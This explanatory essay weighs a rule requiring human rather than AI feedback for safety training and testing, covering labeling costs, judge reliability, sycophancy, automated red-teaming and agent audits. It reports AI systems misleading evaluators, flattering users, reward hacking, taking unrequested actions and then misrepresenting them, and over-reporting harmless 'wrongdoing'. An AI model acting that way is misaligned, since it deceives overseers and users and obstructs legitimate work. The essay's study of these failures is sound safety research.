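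The team would still need retraining whenever the policy changed. A day of training for 1,000 people would cost about $540,000, which is minor, but the labelers would also need time to unlearn the old rule. They would make more mistakes in the first weeks, and they would not all interpret the new instructions the same way. Lambert describes such instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases.

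Vendors can recruit faster than they can train. The feature on 凤凰网 follows a worker called Katya, who received a second offer from Mercor after it canceled her first project. Her onboarding meeting was scheduled for a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she then graded conversations until she had to sleep. This pace may be fine for judging a chatbot's tone, but it would be a poor way to prepare someone to decide which questions about dangerous chemicals deserve an answer.

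Relying on a few vendors also risks interruptions. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in the spring of 2026 and had not resumed it by late July, according to 茄子. A developer that could use AI feedback might manage such an interruption without much trouble. Under the human-only rule, it would need a second vendor or its own staff who already knew the safety instructions.

### Languages and experts

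A company that doesn't deliberately recruit in many languages will end up with labels mostly in English. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where volunteers compare answers from two models. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes on conversations in more than 100 languages. English accounted for 77% of the conversations, Chinese for 5%, and every other language for less than 2%. In a dataset of 1.5 million comparisons with the same mix, the other hundred or so languages would average fewer than 3,000 comparisons each.

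Paid labelers can correct this, but the main difficulty is coordinating them, not the number of hours. Collecting 30,000 comparisons in one language, at two minutes each, takes 1,000 hours, or about a month for six people. Covering 50 languages would add 1.5 million comparisons and $1.5 million to $15 million. But the developer would have to recruit and manage 50 small teams, translate its instructions for each, and find someone who could tell whether the Swahili and Vietnamese teams had understood them in the same way. It would have to repeat much of this whenever the instructions changed. A judge model can apply one set of principles to every language it reads, though it may perform poorly in some of them.

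Experts in dangerous subjects are harder to recruit, even with higher pay. Many people can recognize a request for help making a biological weapon, but far fewer can tell whether a technical answer contains the missing step that would make the weapon work or is harmless textbook material. Most people with that knowledge already have demanding jobs in laboratories, hospitals or government. The developer would also have to vet them carefully, because they would be reading the most dangerous answers the model can produce. Computer security experts are similarly hard to recruit, because they have many other well-paid options.

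Developers can deal with this shortage now by having experts write the grading criteria and a model apply them. The feature on 凤凰网 describes AI companies spending billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and checklists for grading other answers, and each task took hours. A judge model can then apply a checklist to thousands of answers while the person who wrote it works on another checklist.

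The human-only rule would still let experts write checklists, but no judge model could use them in training. The experts would have to grade responses themselves or label enough examples to train a reward model. If a biologist needs half an hour for each comparison, 20,000 comparisons would take 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. At the physicist's rate plus the vendor's margin, they would cost about $2.6 million. That is affordable, but the work could take up much of the time of the few people who can do it.

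### Which safety work would stop being practical

Under the human-only rule, ordinary preference labeling and reading the transcripts of a fixed set of tests would both become slower and more expensive, but they would remain practical for a frontier developer. Anthropic's automated audit of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 involved about 4,100 sessions per model. At an hour per session, a software engineer paid $120 an hour would need about two working years to read one model's sessions, which would cost about $740,000 with a vendor's margin. A team of 50 could finish in two weeks. Having people write the attacks and hold the conversations would cost more.

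Continuous checking would suffer much more. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 look for cheating in a sample of episodes throughout reinforcement learning. In the illustrative run of 82 million answers, a 1% sample would contain about 820,000 episodes. At 15 minutes each, people would need about 100 working years to read them, at a cost of about $37 million at the engineer's rate. They would also have to keep up with the run if the developer wanted to stop the run before the cheating became a habit. A sample of one in 10,000 would take only one working year, but a problem that affected one episode in 50,000 would probably appear in it at most once.

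Labeling costs more when the tasks are long. Two minutes is a reasonable guess for the time it takes to judge a chatbot's answer, but an AI agent can work for hours and leave a record of thousands of actions. A person might need an hour or more to judge whether any of them were unsafe. A reward model could do some of the grading, but people would first have to label many such records to train it. At one hour per comparison, 100,000 comparisons by software engineers would cost about $18 million, more than all 1.5 million comparisons in the first example.

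The strict rule would make reinforcement learning for safety impractical at these sizes. Developers would be unlikely to hire 34,000 graders and would more likely switch to direct preference optimization, which needs only human comparisons. Their labeling bill would then fall back to a few million dollars, and the main loss would be whatever safety reinforcement learning would have added.

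## How reliable are human judgments compared with AI judgments?

Human labels cost at least a hundred times as much as AI labels, so a rule requiring them needs another justification, most obviously higher quality. The evidence that human labels are better is mixed. People often disagree about which answers are harmful, and a good AI judge can agree with a person about as well as another person does. People also share some weaknesses that training can exploit, such as a liking for agreement and confidence. The main strength of human labelers is that their mistakes are less likely to match those of the model being trained.

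### Noise and bias

Noise is random error, such as when a tired labeler clicks the wrong button or picks between two nearly equal answers on a whim. Bias is error that tends in one direction, such as habitually choosing the answer that sounds more confident.

Suppose each labeler picks the safer answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right 84% of the time with five labelers and 98% of the time with 25. Now suppose the less safe answer sounds so persuasive that 60% of labelers choose it. A majority vote of 25 will then be wrong about 85% of the time, and adding more labelers will make a wrong result more likely.

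Developers seldom show the same pair to 25 people, but a reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs averages out noise in much the same way. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe a common way to represent this, which adds a reliability term k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(r(A) − r(B)))

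A labeler with k near zero chooses almost at random, while one with a large k nearly always picks the answer with the higher score. When k is low, the developer must buy more labels, but on average those labels still favor the better answer. A bias changes the scores themselves, so buying more labels doesn't correct it. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the bias through reward hacking.

Manning, which publishes Lambert's textbook, summarizes the book's rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. By that rule alone, human labels would be better once a developer could afford enough of them. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) tested a similar idea by spending equal amounts on human and AI preference data. AI labels did better at small budgets. As budgets grew, human labels caught up on helpfulness but not on summarization.

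### How often people agree about harm

Raw agreement can mislead when harmful answers are rare, because two people who marked everything "safe" would almost always agree. Researchers therefore often report a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

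In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations in which a crowdworker had attacked an Anthropic model, and rate how well the attacker had done at making it say something bad. Agreement (kappa) among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. Excluding the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55. People who had seen the whole conversation still often disagreed about whether the attack had succeeded.

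Labelers and the researchers who employ them can disagree too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on which answer was better only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. If both groups were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 75% of the time. Agreement was higher among OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors, whom it had screened for their ability to spot harmful answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, though this figure covers preferences in general, not just judgments about harm.

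How often human judges agree depends heavily on the question. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people who checked whether a model had refused a harmful request agreed on 183 of 185 answers. But agreement was much lower (kappa 0.55) in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which selected borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had gotten wrong. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, found the most agreement on physical harm and stereotyping and almost none (kappa 0.09) on whether an answer was pitying. Agreement also depends on the model. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people agreed much more closely about the harmfulness of GPT-4o's answers than about that of Claude Sonnet 3.5's, so a team that judges one model consistently may be less consistent on another.

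Better management can remove much of the noise in human judgments. For the safety dataset described in *BeaverTails* (2023), labelers at first disagreed so much that the researchers had to throw out a large portion of the rankings. Labelers differed over whether a factually wrong answer counted as harmful and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers then clarified the criteria, paid above the market rate and made labelers pass a test. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

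That is a real improvement, but labelers can agree and still be wrong. A company that teaches every labeler the same answer about gun control replaces their varied opinions with its own. Giving an AI judge a written constitution has roughly the same effect, but is faster.

Some disagreement also reflects who the labelers are. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. A developer that hires mostly graduates might therefore get slightly more permissive labels, and hiring more graduates wouldn't fix that. But personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% counting combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

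### How closely AI judges match people

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared the judgments of two human labelers and a Gemini model on whether answers were harmful. The two labelers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66. Gemini agreed with one of them at 0.83 and with the other at 0.67, so its agreement with each labeler was at least as high as their agreement with each other.

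*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found a larger difference on a vaguer question, how well an assistant supports its user's ability to make their own decisions. The researchers had 468 online workers assess 900 answers, about five per answer. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score at 0.58 on a scale similar to kappa, while the typical worker agreed with the average of the other workers at only 0.32. One AI label therefore predicted the group's average better than one human label did, which matters because developers usually buy one label per pair. The result doesn't show that o3 judges better than the group, since the group's average was the standard.

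In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two AI judges agreed almost perfectly with the human reference on refusals, but less well on the harder question of whether the model had given unsafe help (kappa between 0.75 and 0.78). Between them, the judges wrongly flagged 13 answers as unsafe and missed two unsafe ones. A model trained on such labels might learn to refuse too much.

AI judges also have different biases. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) ran three specialized safety classifiers on the same answers, and their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, similar to those of Ganguli's reviewers. One of the three, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others but more about chemical and radiological weapons. A developer that relied on it alone would have a model that was stricter about some dangers than others for no good reason.

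Some direct evidence supports paying people to label data. *Paved with True Intents* replaced a safety dataset's original labels with new human ones and trained a classifier on each version. The new labels raised the classifier's score on held-out tests from 0.800 to 0.811, where 1 is perfect, and adding people's written descriptions of the user's intent raised it to 0.822. The gains are small, but they came from the borderline prompts on which people disagreed most.

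### Do people reward flattery?

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, is the best-known bias that critics blame on human feedback. It can be a safety problem, for example when a chatbot assures someone they were right to stop taking their medicine.

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the labelers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But the labelers also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

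The same researchers then wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the answer that agreed with the user still won 45% of the time. That reward model was trained on a mixture of human and AI labels, so these numbers aren't clean evidence against human labelers, though people often quote them that way. When five crowdworkers judged each pair, they usually preferred the correction that explained the mistake, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't able to look anything up.

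Later work suggests that human raters favor agreeable answers less than many people assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable each answer was in three sets of human comparisons.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
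| Chatbot Arena volunteers | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment, paid labelers in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of the gap came from cases where agreeing was appropriate because the user was right. When users made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict, Chatbot Arena's volunteers still favored the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's labelers slightly favored the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the setting. A volunteer on a public website may just pick the answer they like, whereas the Community Alignment project asked people to think about values. Careful recruitment and instructions can probably remove much of this bias, so it is a weak objection to a human-only rule if the labeling teams are well run.

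This objection is stronger against ratings from ordinary users. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within four days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

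Human approval also helped the update get through testing. The small group of users who tried it liked it, and it did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behavior, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

Supporters and opponents of a human-only rule can both cite this case. Experienced people noticed something that the automated tests had missed. But the ratings that helped cause the problem also came from people, and the rule would allow them. Because these ratings are free and plentiful, a developer that could no longer use AI judges might be tempted to rely on them more.

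### Wrong answers that look right

A more serious bias appears when labelers can't tell whether an answer is correct and have to judge it by visible features such as tone, detail and citations. Anthropic told its early crowdworkers that lying wasn't helpful, but they still often preferred answers with broken links, which they could have checked with one click.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this worse. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more when they were right.

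Reinforcement learning barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often afterward. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human judgments of similar arguments. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 47% to 70% with the first and from 41% to 65% with the second. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model wrote tangled code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests the students thought to run.

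These numbers are probably too high. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the stories, so training could reward persuasion but not accuracy. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no reward hacking. They reran only one of the three setups and used no human judges. They agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment measured how strong that incentive is.

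The critique does not affect another of Wen's findings. Before any reinforcement learning, people misjudged 41% to 43% of the story answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They had three minutes for a passage of about 3,700 words, which would take around 15 minutes to read. They also misjudged 31% of the programs.

This problem will grow as models take on harder work. If a model does a day's worth of programming, a labeler with a few minutes can read its summary and perhaps run the program. Finding a security flaw in one of the files it changed could take another engineer a day or more. An advanced mathematical proof is even harder to check, since only a handful of specialists may be able to follow it, and they might need weeks. Labelers would still label such work, and might even agree with one another, but their labels would mostly reflect how trustworthy it looked.

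The human-only rule allows ordinary programs, which can help with some judgments. For example, a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof written in a formal language it supports. But no such program can check whether an AI agent quietly gave itself more access than it needed, or whether a technical answer would help someone make a weapon.

### Human judges with AI help

One solution is to have a model point out possible problems and let a person decide. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to critique code (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated flawless. It sometimes reported nonexistent bugs, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model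 did alone and caught about as many real ones.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, studied people checking facts in AI answers. Using the AI's ratings where it was confident and human ratings elsewhere worked better than using either alone. Giving the human raters an AI assistant also made them more accurate. But they relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

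The human-only rule would forbid OpenAI's method, because a critique is one model's judgment of another model's work. The rule's drafters could exempt tools that only find evidence, since a person would still make every judgment. Without that exemption, labelers would lose help on the tasks they find hardest, where they need it most. Losing this help may be worse than losing the AI labels.

### The biases of AI judges

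AI judges have weaknesses of their own, and many are sensitive to the order of the answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models by having them compare pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model picked the same position both times, and so reversed its preference, in 18% of cases, while the smallest did so in 56%. These models are old now, and the trend suggests that stronger ones are less affected.

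A developer can also correct this bias easily by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which costs less than a cent more per pair. AI judges and people both tend to favor longer answers, so a human-only rule would not remove that bias.

A judge's instructions can create new biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that sound good but might lead a judge to reward flattery, such as empathy and social harmony. They wrote some grading rubrics that emphasized these values and others that played them down, then trained a small Llama model on each. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. The effect was small even though the researchers had selected the values to produce it, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.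 Still, a badly worded line in a rubric affects every label, not just those from one labeler who misread the instructions.

AI judges may also favor their own work, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did so slightly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found more broadly that judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as they grow more capable.

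The best argument for keeping people involved is that an AI judge can share the mistakes of the model it judges. Suppose a model wrongly states that two common medicines are safe to combine. An AI judge trained on much the same text may make the same error, and would then reward the dangerous answer every time. A pharmacist would notice the error immediately, but repeating the question with the answers in a different order, or asking another model from the same company, probably wouldn't reveal it.

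The human-only rule would reduce this danger but not remove it. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, developers often build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a score. Human labels then adjust its scores, but on subjects the labels never covered, it may fall back on the same factual errors as the model being trained.

Developers can benefit from the independence of human judgment without having people supply every label. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a large set of AI labels with a smaller set of human ones, using the human labels to reduce the AI judge's bias. This method outperformed simply mixing the two sets. It can only move the AI labels closer to human opinion, so it can't fix people's own biases. A human-only rule would ban the method, even though it uses people where they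 add the most.

### Would the labels really come from people?

A worker who earns a fixed amount per task has a reason to ask a chatbot for the answer. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues paid crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes and ran a classifier on the text, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study included only a few dozen people, and the task was unusually easy to hand to a chatbot. In a follow-up, the same group estimated the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

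In a survey published in 2025 by the sociologists Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants from an online research platform admitted using a language model to answer open-ended questions. The true rate may be higher, since some people wouldn't admit it. None of these studies measured paid preference labeling, where workers may have signed contracts and have more to lose, so the rate there could be quite different.

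Preference labels are also harder to police than summaries, because a label is a single click and gives a classifier no text to examine, even imperfectly. Blocking copy and paste does little when a worker can photograph the screen with a phone. Attention checks, simple questions meant to catch careless or automated responses, no longer help much either. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to fill out surveys and reported in 2025 that it passed 99.8% of these checks.

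To detect workers who submit a chatbot's choices as their own, a developer could plant pairs that chatbots usually get wrong and people usually get right. These pairs would stop working once newer chatbots got them right. Looking for workers whose choices match a popular chatbot's too closely would work less well. If an AI judge agrees with an honest labeler about as often as another person does, that test would wrongly flag many honest workers.

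If a third of the labelers for a dataset of 1.5 million comparisons secretly used a chatbot, about 500,000 of the labels would come from AI. These hidden AI labels would be worse than open ones because the developer would pay the human price for them without knowing which model made them or what instructions it was given. The developer also couldn't swap the order of the answers or correct for that model's known biases.

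The most reliable way to enforce the rule would be to have people work in supervised offices without phones. That is feasible for a permanent team of 1,000 labelers, but it would be much harder for the biologists and security experts who judge the most dangerous answers, because many of them would have other jobs and expect to do this work from home.

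## Which rare harms would human testers miss?

Human testers would mostly miss failures so rare and odd that nobody thinks to look for them, and failures hidden in the long records that AI agents leave. Automated red-teaming also misses many rare failures, because even the largest audits are tiny compared with a day's use of a popular chatbot. But it checks far more cases for the same money and time, and skilled testers get more done with it.

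### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in some particular way with probability p in any one conversation. The chance that n independent tests find the failure at least once is:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs with probability p in each test, testers need to run n tests, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Conversely, if testers find no failures in n tests, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

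If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of medicine once in a million conversations, testers would need about 3 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes each, those conversations would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. In a service with a billion conversations a day, the same failure would occur about 1,000 times daily.

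| Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it | Work at ten minutes per test | Failures per day in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25 working years | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250 working years | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 25,000 working years | 10 |

A frontier developer could afford the 3 million tests once. At $45 an hour plus a vendor's margin, they would cost about $34 million, and 3,000 people could finish them in roughly a month. But the developer would have to repeat them for every new version of the model, since retraining can introduce new failures. Testers also have to recognize the failure, and if they notice it only half the time, they would need 6 million conversations.

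Automated tests don't reach these numbers either. Anthropic's audit of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 sessions per model. If those had been random conversations, the audit would have had about a 0.4% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

Users would report some rare failures after release, and a rule about training and testing might still let developers use a model to monitor live conversations. But a user who wanted help with a weapon and got it would not complain, and discovering such a failure after release may be too late to prevent the harm.

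### Searching instead of sampling

Red-teamers do much better than this arithmetic suggests because they don't choose conversations at random. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about doses of medicine, and the chatbot recommends a fatal dose in one in 1,000 of those. The overall rate is still one in a million. But a pharmacist who asks only about doses needs just 3,000 tests, which would take about three months instead of 250 years.

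The drawback is that the pharmacist learns less from a clean result. If all 3,000 answers are safe, the 3/n bound applies only to conversations like the ones the pharmacist wrote. Real users misspell drug names, leave out their other medicines and ask on behalf of their children. If the failure depends on one of those details, 3,000 safe answers may be very weak evidence that the model is safe for real users.

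The tests are also not independent when a tester builds each attempt on the last one, or when a few people write most of them. A thousand variations on one idea can be closer to one test than to a thousand independent ones, so more attempts help mainly when they add variety.

Finding a failure doesn't show how common it is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a deliberate search can turn up behavior too rare to matter in practice, and can miss behavior that matters by looking in the wrong place. This applies to both human and automated searches.

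### What crowdworkers found

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* shows what a large group of ordinary people can find. In it, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and they could finish at least two sets an hour. At that rate, all the attacks together took at most about two person-years and cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages.

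The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. When reviewers later sorted a sample by topic, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but nonviolent behavior such as lying and cheating. Attempts to get advice on lying and cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the harm was less obvious. Some attacks were surprising, including a small group that drew out misinformation in subtle ways and another about cruelty to animals.

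Some attacks only appeared to succeed. In 916 attacks, workers tried to get personal information such as home addresses. Anthropic's researchers checked some of the results and found that the model had made up addresses that didn't seem to exist. They couldn't easily check the driver's license and social security numbers.

The attacks that the workers didn't try are more informative. The models had learned partly from computer code, but the researchers found no attacks that asked for malicious programs. When a few Anthropic researchers who knew the models well tested them informally, they also discovered a class of successful attack that appears nowhere in the workers' almost 39,000 paid attempts.

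About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 workers, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Some workers also reused a single template with a few words changed, which let them finish more tasks and earn more. A developer can discourage this by paying by the hour or rewarding new kinds of failure, but either would raise the cost per attack.

These models failed so often that almost anyone could find a failure. If the 38,961 attacks had been random conversations, they would have had a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens once in about 13,000 conversations. The fatal dose in the first example is almost 80 times rarer than that.

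### What automated attackers found

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a DeepMind model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot. A second model flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. A person writing one question a minute would need about four working years to write 500,000 questions.

The researchers also used the attacker to look for other problems. It got the chatbot to repeat private training data and to give out real phone numbers, including hospital numbers, as its own contact details. It also found groups of people whom the chatbot tended to discuss more offensively than others. In these experiments, people chose what to look for and the attacker generated an enormous number of variations.

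Perez and colleagues compared their automatically generated questions with 2,598 that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier project. One version of the automated attacker was about as good as the people at provoking offensive replies, and its questions were about as varied. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for any automated method and 2.3% for the simplest, so a larger share of the automated questions looked innocent. The researchers concluded that the two approaches find different failures and complement each other.

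Automated attackers also repeat themselves, much like the crowdworkers who used templates. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained hardest for success drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but it kept exploiting one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the attacker a different goal for each attack, and in some versions rewarded it for attacks unlike its previous ones. The target was GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, diversity measures how much the attacks differed in meaning, and a score near zero means they were almost identical.

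| Training of the attacker | Answers flagged as unsafe | Diversity | Attacks that achieved their assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only one example to follow | 1% | 0.24 | Not given |
| Rewarded only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Given a separate goal for each attack | 89% | 0.11 | 15% |
| Given separate goals and rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 3% |

Very few attacks achieved the particular goal assigned to them, as the last column shows. The attackers mostly learned to get any flagged answer, rather than the specific harm they were supposed to find. The third column is more encouraging, since the last method's attacks were seven times as diverse as the older one's and still succeeded 79% of the time, but "success" here meant only that an automated moderation filter had flagged the answer.

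Beutel and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, in which an automated attacker succeeds by fooling the grader. A developer that counted flagged answers would think it had thousands of failures to fix when it had only found a fault in its grader. Having people read a few hundred of the supposed successes would expose the mistake with little effort and without a ban on the automated attacker.

People contributed a good deal to this experiment, since its goals came from attacks that human red-teamers had written for Anthropic. Few of those attacks still worked on GPT-4 Turbo as written, but they covered a wide range of topics, and the attacker turned some of them into attacks that did work. Under a human-only rule, a developer would have to pay people to write new attacks whenever the old ones stopped working.

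### Predicting failures before anyone sees them

Jones and colleagues found a way to learn about failures too rare to appear in a test. An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a harmful answer, so a request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 will almost always look safe after one attempt. They instead estimated the probability that each request would produce the harmful answer, in some experiments by repeating the request hundreds of times.

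They then looked only at the requests with the highest probabilities. The highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. If each probability p is given the score −log(−log p), the highest score among n requests rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. From 1,000 requests, for example, they could estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 would be.

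The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk across 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Over a wider set of tests, the figure was 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low in about a third of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

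The method also shows how small risks add up. If each request has its own probability, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each request has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, someone who sends 10,000 requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. A persistent person may therefore get a dangerous answer without writing a clever request.

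Testers could still do much of this under a human-only rule. Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests per substance, but they needed that many mainly to check their forecasts. At ten minutes each, people could write 1,000 requests in about 170 hours. An ordinary program could then send each one to the model hundreds of times and search the answers for a telltale word, as the researchers did in some of their tests. For a team without AI attackers, this may be the best way to learn more from a small number of tests.

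Keyword searches would work poorly for harms such as flattering a user who is having delusions, so someone would have to read every answer. Repeating 1,000 requests 100 times each produces 100,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, one person would need about 1.7 working years to check for one kind of harm.

The forecasts also hold only if the test requests resemble those users will send, and real attackers change their approach when something fails. The researchers tested forecasts at up to 1,000 times the size of the original sample, but a billion conversations, which a service might handle in a day, is about a million times the size of a 1,000-request sample.

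In another experiment, the researchers compared a weaker attacker model with a stronger one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per attempt. In one case the stronger model wrote better attacks, but the weaker one still produced a more effective attack for the same money by making ten times as many attempts. A human tester, at about $11 per ten-minute conversation, is like a very expensive attacker model, so paying for one makes most sense where no number of cheap model attempts would find the same harm.

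### Testing agents on long tasks

A chatbot's failure is usually visible in one screen of text, but an AI agent can work for hours with email, files and programs, and may do something harmful only after it runs into difficulty. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in a June progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. Ten-minute conversations with a tester would seldom put an agent in that kind of difficulty.

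Someone therefore has to build an imaginary workplace for the agent, with colleagues, documents and tools that respond sensibly to its actions. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an auditor model for this, much as the company did in its audit of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Some models tried to report supposed wrongdoing to outsiders even when it was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in candy.

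Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 scenarios. Two auditor models each ran every scenario once, producing 362 transcripts per tested model, and three judges from different companies scored every transcript. Using several judges reduces but doesn't remove the risk that one judge shares the tested model's blind spots. In the audits, xAI's Grok 4 often took actions that nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

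If a person needed a full day to invent the emails, build the fake tools and play the colleagues for one session, 362 sessions would take almost a year and a half of work for each model. A large developer could afford that, but ease of testing also matters. Anthropic says Petri lets researchers test an idea about a model's behavior with only minutes of hands-on effort, so they can try ideas that will probably lead nowhere, which are also the ones most likely to uncover a failure that nobody expected.

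Petri still relies on people. When researchers create new scenarios, they spend most of their time thinking up situations and behaviors worth testing. They then read the transcripts and rewrite scenarios that went wrong. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

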